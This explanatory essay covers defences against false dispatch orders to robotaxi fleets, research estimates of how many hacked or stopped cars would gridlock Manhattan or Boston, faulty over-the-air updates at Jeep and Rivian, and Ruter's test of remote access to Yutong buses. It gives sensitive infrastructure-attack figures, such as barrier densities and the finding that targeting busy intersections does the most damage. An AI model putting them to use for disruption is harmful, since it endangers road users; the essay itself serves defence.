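Suppose an operator receives a message, apparently from a city's emergency office, asking for 80 robotaxis at a stadium to evacuate people from a chemical leak. Several defences could protect the operator against a false order, and each catches something the others miss.

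The emergency office signs its order digitally, as the operator does with its own commands to its vehicles, and the operator's computer checks the signature in a fraction of a second. The check fails if anyone has altered the address or the number of vehicles. The signed part must also include a time and a serial number, or somebody could record a genuine order and send it again the next day. But a thief with an official's unlocked laptop can still sign a false order with the official's key.

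The computer then looks up what the sender's role allows. A dispatcher might have permission to keep vehicles out of six blocks for an hour, but not to send 80 of them to one place. This check matters because some false orders come from insiders. One of the people charged in Białystok with stopping the trains was a police officer, and California's emergency law gives every peace officer in the state the power to redirect a fleet.

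For an order this large, an employee also calls the emergency office back on a number the operator already has on file, since a forger would put their own number in the message. The call catches an order sent with a stolen key unless the thief also controls the office's telephone. It takes a minute or two if someone answers.

A second approver, preferably in another office, then has to agree. This protects against a dishonest official, but it would more often catch honest mistakes, such as choosing the wrong stadium. It works only if the approver looks at the map. Someone who receives thirty requests a day and has never refused one will approve the next without reading it, so the rule should apply only to orders that are rare and large.

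None of these checks would have stopped Walz's group, whose members were real customers using their own accounts. A limit on how many vehicles can be at one place or on their way there would have helped. The dispatch service counts all these vehicles, whether they are responding to an official's order or to 50 separate bookings, and compares the total with the room on the street. Beyond the limit, it can hold vehicles a few blocks away or offer passengers a pick-up on a wider road. Real crowds will reach the limit too, and some concertgoers will have to walk further, but without it they would have waited in a jam. One operator's limit doesn't count its rivals' vehicles, so for a big event the city would have to divide the space among the companies.

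Automatic expiry limits the damage from any false order that gets through. Every order has an end time, and the operator drops it then unless the sender renews it. But if an order expired while a fire was still burning, vehicles would return to the area. The operator should therefore warn the sender a few minutes before the end time and, if nobody replies, keep vehicles out for a short while longer.

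### How long a check may take

All of this takes time, and an emergency order that takes ten minutes to verify is often useless, since a fire crew can arrive in two. Having no quick channel is worse. On 20 September 2026, a Waymo vehicle drove into a farmers' market in Denver and nobody there knew how to stop it, according to TechSpot's *A driverless Waymo car wandered into a farmers market* (2026).

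An order that needs no verification invites abuse, however, and California accepts orders by any commonly available communication method. A simple calculation helps to set the balance. Let *p* be the share of orders that are false, *F* the cost of obeying a false one, and *D* the cost of delaying a genuine one by a minute. If a check catches every false order, it is worth doing as long as it takes less than

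*pF* / ((1 − *p*)*D*) minutes.

Suppose one order in a hundred is false and delaying a genuine order costs $1,000 a minute. A false order to avoid a few blocks might cost $5,000 in detours, which justifies a check of about three seconds. That is enough time for a computer to verify a signature but not for a telephone call. A false order that sends 300 vehicles onto an evacuation route might cost $1 million, which justifies a check of about ten minutes.

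These costs are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, so the formula is more useful for showing which quantities matter. The share of false orders is the least stable quantity, because it depends on the checks. If people learn that an operator obeys any caller, and one order in five becomes false, even the $5,000 order justifies a 75-second check. An operator that has never received a false order therefore can't conclude that its checks are unnecessary.

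When an order is easy to reverse, the operator can avoid most of the conflict by obeying it first and checking it while the vehicles reroute. If the call-back doesn't confirm the order, the operator cancels it, and the vehicles lose a few minutes to detours.

### Light checks for "avoid", heavy checks for "converge"

Operators already use reversible orders without much trouble. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo withdrew from downtown Los Angeles during the immigration protests of June 2025, after people had burned several of its vehicles, but kept running elsewhere in the region. If the withdrawal had proved unnecessary, the company could have reopened the area with one more message. By contrast, canceling an order that has jammed 300 vehicles on a bridge does not clear the jam.

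A reasonable division of checks would look like this:

| Order | Checks before the operator obeys | Limits afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or move one vehicle, from someone beside it | A short conversation and a look through the vehicle's cameras | Affects only that vehicle |
| Avoid a few blocks | Automatic check of signature and role | Lapses after 10 minutes unless a call-back confirms it |
| Leave a district | The same, plus an automatic forecast of traffic on the exit roads | Vehicles leave in groups |
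| Converge on one place | Signature, role, call-back and second approver | Vehicles beyond the street's capacity wait elsewhere |
| Stop many vehicles in their lanes | The same as for converging | Staff review the order every few minutes, and no vehicle restarts by itself |

The heavy check on stopping in the lane does not usually have to delay the response to a dangerous fault. If engineers discover that a new software version ignores red lights, ten minutes is far too long to wait, but they should usually order the vehicles to pull over at the nearest safe place, which requires only a light check. Stopping in the lane is for the rare fault that makes even pulling over more dangerous than standing in traffic. The operator's engineers can prepare for such a fault by having a second approver on duty at all hours, which cuts the delay to about a minute.

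Evacuations are a harder case, because a hospital that needs 80 vehicles needs them soon. After the automatic check, the operator could immediately send the ten vehicles the street can take and hold the other 70 until the call-back is complete. This would limit a false order to ten pointless trips and barely delay a genuine evacuation, because the other 70 vehicles would have had to queue anyway.

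An order's wording is also a poor guide to its effects. An order to avoid two of a city's three bridges, for example, sends the vehicles to the third. Before applying any order, the routing service should therefore calculate where the vehicles would go, and require the heavy check if any street would receive more than it can hold. The calculation takes a computer seconds. It has to include orders already in force, because several small closures from different departments can together overload a street without anyone intending it.

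Some fire departments will not have signing keys for years, and an officer may have only a telephone. In those cases, the operator has to verify the order by calling back the dispatch centre instead of checking a signature. An operator with a two-minute legal deadline needs explicit permission to apply the order provisionally and cancel it if nobody at the centre can confirm it.

The same limits should apply to the operator's supervisors, who send most fleet commands and can make the same mistakes as an official. The limits should also run on a separate computer with separate passwords. Otherwise, an intruder who reaches the dispatch server could switch off the limit on vehicles and then send the order. Even on a separate computer, the limits would not stop an intruder who disables the vehicles directly instead of rerouting them.

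## How many disabled cars would block Manhattan

An intruder who can disable enough vehicles can close a city without rerouting any. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) estimated that closing Manhattan would take 13 stopped cars per kilometre of traffic lane, or about a fifth of the cars on the road at rush hour. The estimate covers any internet-connected car, including those with human drivers. They did not study how an intruder might gain control of the cars or how likely that is.

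The model places the stopped cars at random. A street closes when stopped cars span all its lanes, and stays open if drivers can weave between them. The city gridlocks when the open streets no longer form a connected network.

### From stopped cars to a closed street

*Collective behavior and emergent risks* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2017) describes the same team's earlier simulation of a straight road a kilometre long. Each simulated car speeds up towards the speed its driver prefers, slows when it gets within 58 metres of the car ahead, and changes lane when that helps it and its neighbours. Human drivers take two seconds on average to adjust their speed, a value the team measured from traffic videos and government data. The team assumed that automated cars take a tenth of a second.

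Before the team stopped any cars, peak traffic flow was nearly 20% higher on a road with only automated cars than with human drivers. When the team stopped all the automated cars at once on a road with an even mix of human and automated cars, peak flow fell by nearly 60%, and in denser traffic nothing moved. Stopping just 10% to 20% of the cars also reduced flow substantially, although automating that share had brought little benefit.

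Traffic stood still in 89% of the data and flowed about as fast as the average for the road predicted in the other 11%, depending on whether the stopped cars had formed a barrier across every lane. To check this, the team placed obstacles at random on an empty road and counted how often they formed a barrier. The result matched the simulation, as did a second traffic model with quite different rules.

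A simple approximation captures this geometry. Suppose a street has *n* lanes in one direction and is *L* metres long, with *ρ* stopped cars per metre of lane. Two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes leave no way through if one is less than *a* metres ahead of the other. The first lane holds *ρL* stopped cars on average, and each of them has an average of 2*aρ* stopped cars close enough in the next lane. The average number of complete barriers on the street is therefore

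*M* = *ρL*(2*aρ*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>

and the chance that the street has at least one is roughly

*P* = 1 − e<sup>−*M*</sup>

At Manhattan's threshold of 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, a two-lane street 200 metres long has a 44% chance of closing. This calculation uses 8.5 metres for *a*, a reasonable value because a stopped car closed about that much of its lane to human drivers in the 2017 simulation. Then *ρL* is 2.6, 2*aρ* is 0.22 and *M* is 0.57. The same street would have a 93% chance of closing with one lane and a 12% chance with three. Halving the number of stopped cars reduces the two-lane chance to 13%, because a barrier across two lanes needs two cars in the right places.

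### How a city breaks into islands

The team used percolation theory to extend its analysis from one street to a whole city. The theory can describe how water seeps through porous rock, which happens only if the pores join into a continuous path. Plugging pores at random changes very little at first because water can flow around them. Near a critical number of plugged pores, the remaining paths disappear almost all at once.

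The same happens with streets. In 1980 the mathematician Harry Kesten proved that once half the streets in a very large square grid have closed at random, it is impossible to cross town. The two-lane street above has a 44% chance of closing, which is near that threshold. Manhattan's streets vary in length and width, so the team applied its blocking model to the real street network.

In *When Cyberattacks Bring Traffic to a Halt*, Thomas puts the threshold of 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane at about 30% of Manhattan's midday traffic. According to Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), disabling 20% of cars at rush hour would be enough to stop drivers from crossing town, though they could still move around a few blocks. Both percentages match the 13-car threshold if Manhattan has about 43 cars per kilometre of lane at midday and 65 at rush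 hour.

Fewer disabled cars would be enough to delay emergency services. If 10% of cars stopped at rush hour, or 20% in lighter daytime traffic, ambulances and fire engines could no longer get through quickly. They could still reach most places, but only along a few streets and behind traffic that was barely moving.

Some evidence suggests that real traffic behaves like this without any attack. *Quantum percolation theory for dynamic propagation connectivity of transport networks* (2026) recounts a 2015 study in which live data showed Beijing's road network changing from one connected whole to fragments over the course of a day. *Quantifying Traffic Patterns with Percolation Theory* (2025) describes a test on a map of Seoul with more than 42,000 intersections. The researchers deleted every road slower than a cut-off speed, then raised the cut-off until the remaining network broke apart. The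 breaking point closely followed the average speed of traffic (a correlation of 0.91). This supports using percolation theory, but not the figure of 13 cars, because a slow road still lets traffic through.

### Dividing the fleet into groups

The team proposes compartmentalization, or dividing a fleet into separately controlled groups so that one fault or intrusion reaches only part of it. If no single network controls more cars than the threshold, one intrusion cannot close the city. The 2017 paper gives the example of ten independent networks, each with a tenth of all vehicles, and concludes that traffic would generally keep flowing after an intrusion into one of them. By the later Manhattan figures, though, losing 10% of cars at rush hour would already delay ambulances, so ten networks would be too few if every car were connected.

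In general, if a fleet makes up a share *s* of all traffic and the city can tolerate losing less than a share *q*, surviving *k* intrusions at once takes more than

*ks* / *q* groups.

Suppose a fleet makes up 40% of rush-hour traffic in a city like Manhattan. The table uses the 200-metre, two-lane street from before.

| Equal groups | Share of traffic that one intrusion stops | Chance that the street closes | Effect on the city |
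|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90% | Traffic freezes |
| 2 | 20% | 44% | Traffic is at the point of freezing |
| 4 | 10% | 13% | Ambulances can't get through quickly |
| 8 | 5% | 4% | Below both thresholds |

With eight groups, two intrusions on the same day would bring the total back to 10%. An operator would need at least nine groups to keep ambulances moving even then.

Dividing the fleet also gives intruders more targets. If each of the eight groups is as likely to suffer an intrusion as the undivided fleet was, there will be eight times as many intrusions. Division is still clearly worthwhile on two-lane streets, because eight small intrusions together close fewer streets than one large one. On one-lane streets, where a single car can block the way, each small intrusion closes 48% of streets and the large one closes 99%, so the eight together cause nearly four times as many closures.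 The case for division there is that a city can recover more easily from eight days of partial closures than from one day when all traffic stops.

The groups must actually be independent. If they all run software with the same flaw, or accept updates signed with the same key, one intrusion can still reach all of them. Sharing remote assistants creates a similar dependence. During San Francisco's blackout of December 2025, even if the vehicles had been divided into eight groups, they would still have waited for the same assistants.

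How the operator assigns vehicles to groups also matters. Grouping them by district, the obvious method, would let an intrusion stop 40% of the traffic in one district and close it. In Georgia Tech's account, lead author Skanda Vivek recommended making sure that cars next to each other can't be hacked at the same time. A dispatch service could come close to this by spreading each group across the city, so that an intrusion stops one car in twenty everywhere.

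### Jams that spread through Boston

The 20% estimate for Manhattan covers only the first moments after cars stop, when each street is either open or closed. It leaves out the traffic that soon backs up from closed streets into the streets around them, so the real threshold is probably lower. A follow-up study of grids of one-lane roads by Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*, calls the 20% figure an upper bound and finds that even a low share of stopped cars causes gridlock if they stay long enough.

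Vivek (2021), in *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks*, works out how the jam grows. The test grid has 80 road segments, each 200 metres long with room for 25 cars, and an average trip uses five segments. If *b* segments are blocked, the chance that a trip runs into one of them is

1 − (1 − 5/80)<sup>*b*</sup>

which is 6% for a single blocked segment and about 90% for 40. Every 25 cars that join the queue block another segment. Once 100 cars are waiting behind the first blockage, five segments are blocked and 28% of trips end in the jam, so it grows faster and faster until new cars can no longer enter the grid.

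Vivek then applied the method to Boston, using phone records of trips between 7:30 and 8:30 a.m. A tenth of the fastest routes went through a single intersection, and almost 80% went through at least one of the busiest 5% of intersections. Vivek estimated that if the busiest intersections closed, stopped cars would fill half the city's road space in two to four hours, depending on how many closed at the start. Closing more than 5% made little difference. *Urban road network vulnerability and resilience to large-scale attacks* (Vivek and Conner, 2021) is a later version of this work.

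These estimates are probably too pessimistic. The phone records show where trips began and ended but not the route, so Vivek gave every driver the route that would be fastest on empty roads. At rush hour, many drivers avoid the main roads because they expect them to be slow, so real traffic is less concentrated than simulated traffic. In the simulation, drivers also never turn around, and nobody removes the stopped cars.

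The paper also proposes an early-warning measure for cities. The measure counts the roads where traffic has slowed to less than a quarter of the speed limit, and gives more weight to those near critical intersections. On a day of Boston data from November 2020, it showed the expected rush-hour peaks. That day contained no attack, so the test doesn't show whether the measure would detect one. An operator would normally notice an attack sooner, since it can see its own vehicles stop.

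### Random stops and deliberate ones

Disabled cars disrupt a city less when they stop at random places, because many of them end up on streets that few people need. In *Robustness assessment of urban road networks in densely populated cities*, Kozhabek and Chai (2025) compared random closures of intersections with several targeted strategies and found that closing the intersections that lie on many shortest routes did the most damage to the network as a whole. They used street maps from ten cities, so the result is not specific to Boston.

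The street layout also affects the damage. *Resilient by Design* (Boeing, 2024) describes 2.4 billion simulated trips in more than 8,000 urban areas, with road closures that imitated floods, earthquakes and targeted attacks. Street networks with more connections and fewer chokepoints were disrupted less. Peter Yunker, who co-led the Manhattan study, similarly expected Atlanta, Boston and Los Angeles to suffer more than Manhattan, which has a regular grid.

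A threshold for the whole city therefore gives little protection against vehicles that converge on one place. At 13 cars per kilometre, 300 robotaxis could bring only 23 kilometres of lane to the threshold. But in 2025, pranksters summoned 50 Waymos to a dead-end street. If that street had 400 metres of lane, the density was 125 cars per kilometre, the maximum in Vivek's model of Boston. Compartmentalization does not help against false bookings either, because each group would accept its share of them. An operator's limit on vehicles per street would have to count the vehicles from all its groups together.

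### Turning round and towing

The model also leaves out how people clear a jam. Drivers caught behind a barrier can reverse out, cross into the opposite lanes or mount the kerb, and police can turn traffic back at the last open junction. These responses raise the number of stopped cars needed to block a city, but they work much less well once the queue has filled the street behind.

Towing crews can reopen streets well before they have removed every stopped car. If 1,300 cars stopped on 100 kilometres of lane, all in two-lane streets like the one above, 50 crews taking half an hour per car would need 13 hours to remove them all. But by the formula, these streets would contain only about 144 barriers, and removing one car from a barrier opens a gap. Crews that knew which cars to take first could reopen every street in an hour and a half.

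That would be faster than the two to four hours it takes half of Boston to fill up, if the crews can reach the cars. The crews would need each vehicle's position, accurate to the lane, within minutes. The operator will often have this from each vehicle's last report, and should keep a copy where an intruder in the fleet's control system can't erase it.

### When the cars keep moving

A compromised car can also do more dangerous things than stop. In *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Silwal, Gao and colleagues (2026) simulated nine automated cars following one another in a single lane at about 36 kilometres an hour. Each car uses the position and speed of up to three cars ahead, calculates a safe acceleration for itself based on each one, and picks the most cautious. The simulation assumes the worst case, in which both the wireless messages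 and the car's own sensors give false readings.

When false data made the cars ahead seem 80 metres further away than they were, the fifth car sped up and hit the fourth. When the data made those cars seem ten times slower, the fifth car slowed down and delayed the car behind it by less than four seconds. Ten seconds of forced braking delayed that car by about 11 seconds. Neither slowdown caused a collision. Interfering with three cars at once caused two crashes.

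Silwal and colleagues conclude that making a car accelerate is more dangerous than making it slow down. This is convincing for a line of automated cars, since each one brakes when the car in front does, but less certain for a real road, because the simulation has no reaction times, lane changes or human drivers. During the Apollo Go stoppage in Wuhan in March 2026, at least one human driver hit a stationary robotaxi.

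Choosing the size of a group by the traffic it could block ignores the injuries it could cause. A group with 5% of a city's cars is too small to close the streets, but it could injure many people if all its cars accelerated. To guard against this, each car has to run a collision check that uses its own sensors and that no outside message can change.

### Robotaxis and the threshold

Georgia Tech's 2019 account opens with an imagined attack on Manhattan in 2026, but Manhattan actually has almost no driverless cars to disable. Political opposition has kept Waymo's robotaxi service out of New York, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026). Tesla's cars there have a person in the driver's seat, and testing without one would need city and state approval, according to *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026).

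Waymo's largest fleet, about 1,200 vehicles in the San Francisco region, is far below the Manhattan threshold. Its service area covers more than 860 square kilometres, according to Herger. If each square kilometre contained just 10 kilometres of lane, a low figure for a built-up area, there would be about one Waymo for every seven kilometres of lane. The threshold density is roughly 90 times as high. DiMauro reported that Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. If all of them drove in the San Francisco region, their density would still be less than a fifth of the threshold.

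No stoppage so far has closed a city, which is consistent with the model. Traffic in Wuhan kept moving on most roads after at least 100 robotaxis stopped, and San Francisco did not split into areas cut off from each other during the blackout. This is weak support, because the number of stopped cars was so far below the threshold that almost any model would have predicted the same.

The model fits the incidents involving emergency services badly. It suggests that ambulances have trouble getting through when 10% of all cars have stopped, but in San Francisco a single Waymo vehicle delayed an ambulance on a night when the fleet was a tiny share of traffic. The threshold describes how easily an ambulance can get around the city in general, but a crew on its way to a patient needs one particular street. To protect ambulances, a city should watch for stopped vehicles near hospitals and fire stations,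 however small the fleet is.

Ordinary connected cars could reach the threshold much sooner than robotaxis. Vivek and colleagues estimate that almost 40% of American vehicles can connect to the internet, so an intruder would have to stop about half of those at rush hour. Jesse Silverberg, who also worked on the Manhattan model, admitted to Thomas that this would be difficult. But a few manufacturers make a large share of the city's cars, and each can send software to the cars it makes.

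## Control through software: the Jeep update of 2025 and Norway's bus test

A carmaker can disable its customers' cars by mistake. On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep sent an over-the-air update to its Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids, and some of them then lost power while moving. The cars had installed the software because it came from the company authorized to send it. Anyone else able to send software that the cars would install could also have stopped them. The same is true of a robotaxi, regardless of the destination its dispatch service has set.

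### A weekend of stalled Jeeps

*Jeep Wrangler 4xe Owners Still Waiting for Answers* (Hurd, 2025) describes a post in which Jeep's support team said the update was supposed to patch the telematics unit, which connects the car to the mobile network. But the new software could disrupt communication between this unit and the computer that controls the hybrid drive. That computer could then reset itself, and if this happened on the road, the car lost drive power without warning. One owner told Hurd that her car had shut off in the street five times within two blocks.

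Jeep's engineers cancelled the update, and on Saturday evening they sent a second one that restored the previous version. *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* (Bell, 2025) reports that owners had agreed to Friday's update by tapping a pop-up message, but the fix was installed without their approval. That was the right choice in an emergency, but it also shows that Jeep never needed owners' consent to change the software and had asked on Friday only by choice.

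The fix could reach a car only if the car was switched on and had good mobile coverage, so a Jeep in an underground garage kept the faulty version. Owners could not check which version they had, because both showed the same number on the screen. Hurd advised owners whose cars were misbehaving to accept the next update, and everyone else to defer all updates until further notice. An owner who had installed the faulty software but not yet noticed a problem might therefore have deferred the fix.

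NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which the manufacturer, FCA US, submitted a week after the update, covers the 24,238 vehicles that may have received the software. It does not estimate how many lost power. By 14 October, NHTSA, the American safety regulator, had more than 200 complaints, and its Canadian counterpart had seven. FCA US had another 235 customer, field and service records, some of which probably describe the same cars. The company knew of no crashes or injuries.

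The company's safety office opened its investigation on 14 October, the day both regulators got in touch and three days after the engineers sent the fix. Either nobody told the safety office over the weekend or it did not act until Tuesday. Bell also found posts from owners whose dealers did not know that the update was causing the trouble. In a robotaxi company, a similar delay could leave dispatchers sending out vehicles that the software engineers already knew were faulty.

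The fault still had no permanent repair after the company restored the old version. The recall report describes an interim measure, an "update to the backend policy", which probably means a change of settings on the company's servers, and says that a final remedy was still under development. The faulty software had gone out in a day. Nearly six weeks later, on 20 November, the company mailed interim letters, according to *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025), a copy of the recall record. FCA US's *Important Safety Recall*, the text of the letter, told owners that no remedy was available yet.

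### Rivian sends the wrong file

Rivian, an American maker of electric pickups and SUVs, had a similar problem on 13 November 2023. It cancelled an update within two hours of releasing it, but by then 1,463 vehicles had installed it. Their central screens, which controlled the defroster, stopped working properly, so drivers could have been left with a fogged windscreen. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2023) records no crashes. Rivian released a corrected version two days later, and by 19 November every affected vehicle had it.

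The cause was a mistake at the last step before release. Wassim Bensaid, who ran Rivian's software engineering, wrote on Reddit that someone had sent out "the wrong build with the wrong security certificates", according to Electrek's *Rivian software update bricks infotainment system, fix not obvious*. Rivian had put a different version through several rounds of testing with users.

Such faults are fairly common. The Autopian lists updates that disabled Lucid cars, and one from the satellite radio company SiriusXM that made the screens of certain Audis restart endlessly. That update came from a supplier, so a list of everyone who can change a fleet's software has to include suppliers as well as the manufacturer.

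In 2026, Mercedes-Benz recalled 144,049 vehicles in the United States, far more than were involved in the Jeep case, because their infotainment software could reset itself. NHTSA's record shows that the company identified the vehicles by software version. It is unclear whether this fault, like the Jeep's, arrived in an update, but the recall shows how many vehicles can run the same faulty version at once.

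### From the engineer's desk to the car

A software update typically goes through six steps, though companies differ in the details.

1. Engineers build the update by turning their source code into a file that the vehicle's computers can run.
2. The company signs the file with its secret key.
3. Testers install the signed file on test benches and company vehicles.
4. The company releases it to a small share of the fleet, watches those vehicles for a set time, and sends it to the next group only if they behave normally. Engineers call this a staged release.
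5. Each vehicle checks the signature and installs the file, normally while parked.
6. If something goes wrong, the vehicle or the company rolls back the update by restoring the previous version.

| Step | Jeep, October 2025 | Rivian, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The file contained a fault that could reset the hybrid drive's computer | A sound file existed, but someone picked another |
| Sign | No reported problem | The file carried the wrong security certificates |
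| Test | Testing did not stop the fault from reaching customers | Users had tested a different file |
| Staged release | The recall report mentions none | The recall report mentions none, but Rivian stopped the release within two hours |
| Install | Owners agreed, and the fault appeared once they drove | Owners agreed, and the screen failed |
| Roll back | Automatic after about a day, but only for cars switched on and in coverage | No return to the old version; a corrected one followed after two days |

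Rivian could easily have prevented its mistake. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint of any file, which changes if even one character of the file changes. If the release system rejects every file whose fingerprint doesn't match the one that passed testing, an employee who picks the wrong file gets an error message. A signature can't prevent this mistake, since a company can sign the wrong file.

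The Jeep fault is harder to guard against because a patch to one part of the car affected another. A team testing a telematics patch might reasonably check that the car still connects to the network and not think to drive it for an hour in hybrid mode. FCA US left the cause blank in its recall report, so outsiders cannot tell whether testers missed the fault or never ran a test that could have revealed it.

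### How large the first group should be

A staged release could have caught Jeep's fault early. If a fault shows itself in a share *p* of vehicles while the company is watching, the chance that it appears at least once in a group of *n* vehicles is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

which reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/*p*. In Jeep's case, the regulator had about 200 complaints from at most 24,238 vehicles after four days, which makes *p* roughly 0.8%. A first group of 360 cars would therefore have had a 95% chance of producing a complaint in that time. One complaint is easy to dismiss, but a group of 1,000 would have produced about eight, all describing the same strange failure. The other 23,000 cars would have kept their old software.

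A robotaxi operator could do better than this because it does not have to wait for complaints. Its vehicles can report a reset within seconds, even one that no owner would notice because the vehicle was parked.

Staging works badly for rare faults, however. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that strikes one vehicle in 100,000, a company would need a first group of 300,000, many times the size of any robotaxi fleet. Staging also misses faults that appear only in particular conditions. A week of monitoring in August would reveal little about a defroster, and faults in an update that changes how vehicles treat junctions without working traffic lights, like Waymo's after the San Francisco blackout, may not appear until the next power cut. Each group should at least contain vehicles from every city and of every model, so that the first to receive the update are not all driving in similar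 conditions, such as Phoenix sunshine.

The pop-up message also staggered the rollout by accident. Rivian's owners chose when to install the update, so only 1,463 had done so when the company stopped it two hours later. Robotaxis have no individual owners to make that choice, so an operator can update every vehicle at the depot in one night and send them all out in the morning with the same fault.

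### When the old version cannot come back

Many devices keep two copies of their software. An update overwrites the spare copy, and the device restarts from it. If a self-test fails, the device automatically returns to the old copy. This protects well against damaged files and interrupted installations. It might not have helped the Jeeps, whose update installed normally and caused trouble only later.

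After that, a remote rollback depends on the connection. Jeep was lucky that the connection survived, because the update changed the same unit that had to receive the fix. If the new software had cut the mobile connection as well as the drive power, every affected car would have needed a technician. For a robotaxi fleet, that could mean retrieving vehicles one at a time from wherever they had stopped, as Baidu's crews had to in Wuhan. An operator should update the communications unit separately, in smaller groups of vehicles than usual, and keep a second way to reach each vehicle.

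Easy rollback also creates a security risk. If last year's version has a known weakness, an intruder who can make a vehicle return to that version can exploit it. Manufacturers can set a minimum version and block vehicles from installing anything older, but then a vehicle cannot roll back if the minimum version itself has a fault. They can reduce this risk by waiting to raise the minimum until the new version has run on the whole fleet for some weeks.

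### The cost of waiting

The main objection to staging is that it leaves known faults in place for longer. In 2025 Volvo discovered that some of its hybrids and electric cars could lose their brakes completely while going downhill. One serious incident had already been captured on video. NHTSA urged owners to install the over-the-air repair immediately, and sending it to 1% of cars and then waiting a week would have been hard to defend.

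A rough calculation separates the urgent cases from the others. Let *q* be the chance that a new update is itself faulty, *b* the share of vehicles that a faulty update would disable before the company withdrew it, and *h* the share that the existing fault disables each day. If the failures are equally dangerous and staging would catch a faulty update, it is worth a delay of up to

*qb* / *h* days.

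As an invented example, suppose one update in 50 is faulty and a faulty one disables one vehicle in 100. If the existing fault disables one vehicle in a million each day, the company can wait up to 200 days. If it disables one in a thousand, the limit is about five hours. The formula doesn't depend on fleet size, but the decision should, because vehicles that fail together take much longer to clear, as in the Wuhan example. A longer delay than the formula gives is therefore justified for a robotaxi fleet.

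CBT News reports that Volvo's fault may have come from a software version introduced that April, which dealers installed by hand and which included a change to make the brake pedal feel "less stiff". If Volvo had released that version more slowly, it might not have needed such an urgent repair.

For private cars, a few days of staging is also short compared with the time owners take to get a repair. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V239* (2026) covers a Ford recall of 24,655 vehicles for a software error that could cut drive power. Ford began notifying owners in June 2025. By the first-quarter 2026 report, 19,312 vehicles (78%) had received the remedy. More than 5,000 were still without it after about ten months, and holding it back for four days would have made almost no difference to their owners.

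Robotaxi operators update their vehicles much faster, so staging accounts for a larger share of their total delay. But an operator can park its fleet until it has tested the repair on a first group of vehicles, whereas Volvo could only ask its customers to stop driving or to turn off regenerative braking, which slows the car with its electric motor. Parking the fleet costs money and strands some passengers, but it removes most of the danger from the old fault without adding the danger of an untested update.

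Security fixes are the hardest updates to release in stages, because once a company releases one, attackers can compare the old and new files to find the weakness and use it against vehicles that don't yet have the fix. The stages should therefore be short, perhaps hours instead of days, and someone should monitor the release throughout.

### Two buses inside a mountain

Jeep and Rivian were trying to improve their vehicles. Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, wanted to know what a manufacturer could do if it meant harm. In the summer of 2025 it tested two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL. The tests took place in an isolated space inside a mountain, where the rock presumably helped control which signals reached the buses.

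A Newsday photograph from the test, in Sandvika, near Oslo, is dated 14 August. *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean institute RSIS, puts the test on 5 November, but Ruter had already published its results by then. Bus-News names Tor Indstøy, a risk manager at the telecoms company Telenor, among the outside experts who helped.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics. This included access to the system that controls the battery and power supply, over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. The Dutch bus could not receive over-the-air updates, so its manufacturer had no comparable access.

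The experts also found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform whose clients include Yutong. They reported these to the platform's provider, which has since fixed them. The weaknesses may be more worrying than the SIM card, because outsiders might have been able to use the manufacturer's access without the manufacturer knowing.

Ruter found no evidence that the buses were filming Norwegians for a foreign power, since their cameras had no internet connection. Its account does not describe anyone taking over the steering or Yutong sending a command to stop. Fortune (2025) wrote that the test showed the manufacturer "could remotely turn them off", which fairly summarizes the access but could suggest that somebody had tried it.

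The bus's simple design made it easy to protect. Its systems are not closely integrated, and only one outside connection reaches the critical functions, so Ruter can cut the bus off by blocking that connection. Ruter can also delay incoming signals and inspect updates before the bus receives them. The experts compared the buses to cars from 2016 and warned that buses will be harder to protect once they have more driver assistance and automation. A robotaxi is already much more automated, and it needs its connection for dispatch and remote assistance, so an operator cannot simply block the link.

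### Yutong's reply

Yutong calls remote control of its buses "technically impossible" in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. It says that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that these affect comfort, the interface and diagnostics but not the systems that control the vehicle. Data from its buses in the European Union is encrypted and stored on Amazon servers in Frankfurt.

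Yutong and Ruter may partly disagree about what "remote control" means. If it means steering a bus from China, Yutong could be right, and Ruter never claimed otherwise. But access to the power supply is enough to stop a bus, because it can't move without battery power. Yutong's promise about approval describes how Yutong behaves, whereas Ruter was asking what the bus would accept if Yutong, or someone using its access, behaved differently. The location of the data doesn't affect what the bus would accept.

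The American cases also weaken the assurance that updates affect only comfort and diagnostics. Jeep's update was for the communications unit but cut power to the wheels, which shows that a manufacturer can stop a vehicle while intending to change only a harmless part of it. Rivian's update disabled a screen and, with it, the defroster.

### Ability and intent

Ruter's test is good evidence that Yutong could misuse its access to the buses, but no evidence that it intends to. This access has an ordinary purpose, and Jeep used similar access to repair its customers' cars that Saturday evening. EVMagz reports that Ruter stressed that the risk is theoretical, and puts the number of Yutong buses in Norway at around 850.

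A manufacturer's ability to stop its buses remotely matters even if it has no intention of doing so, because a bus may run for a decade or more, and in that time the manufacturer's owners, its government's demands and the people who hold its passwords may change. A transport authority that waits for evidence of hostile plans will probably not get it until the buses stop. But this ability alone does not justify treating one country's manufacturers as saboteurs, since almost every company that sends over-the-air updates to a vehicle's drive system has it. The better response is to limit what any of these companies can do without the operator's agreement.

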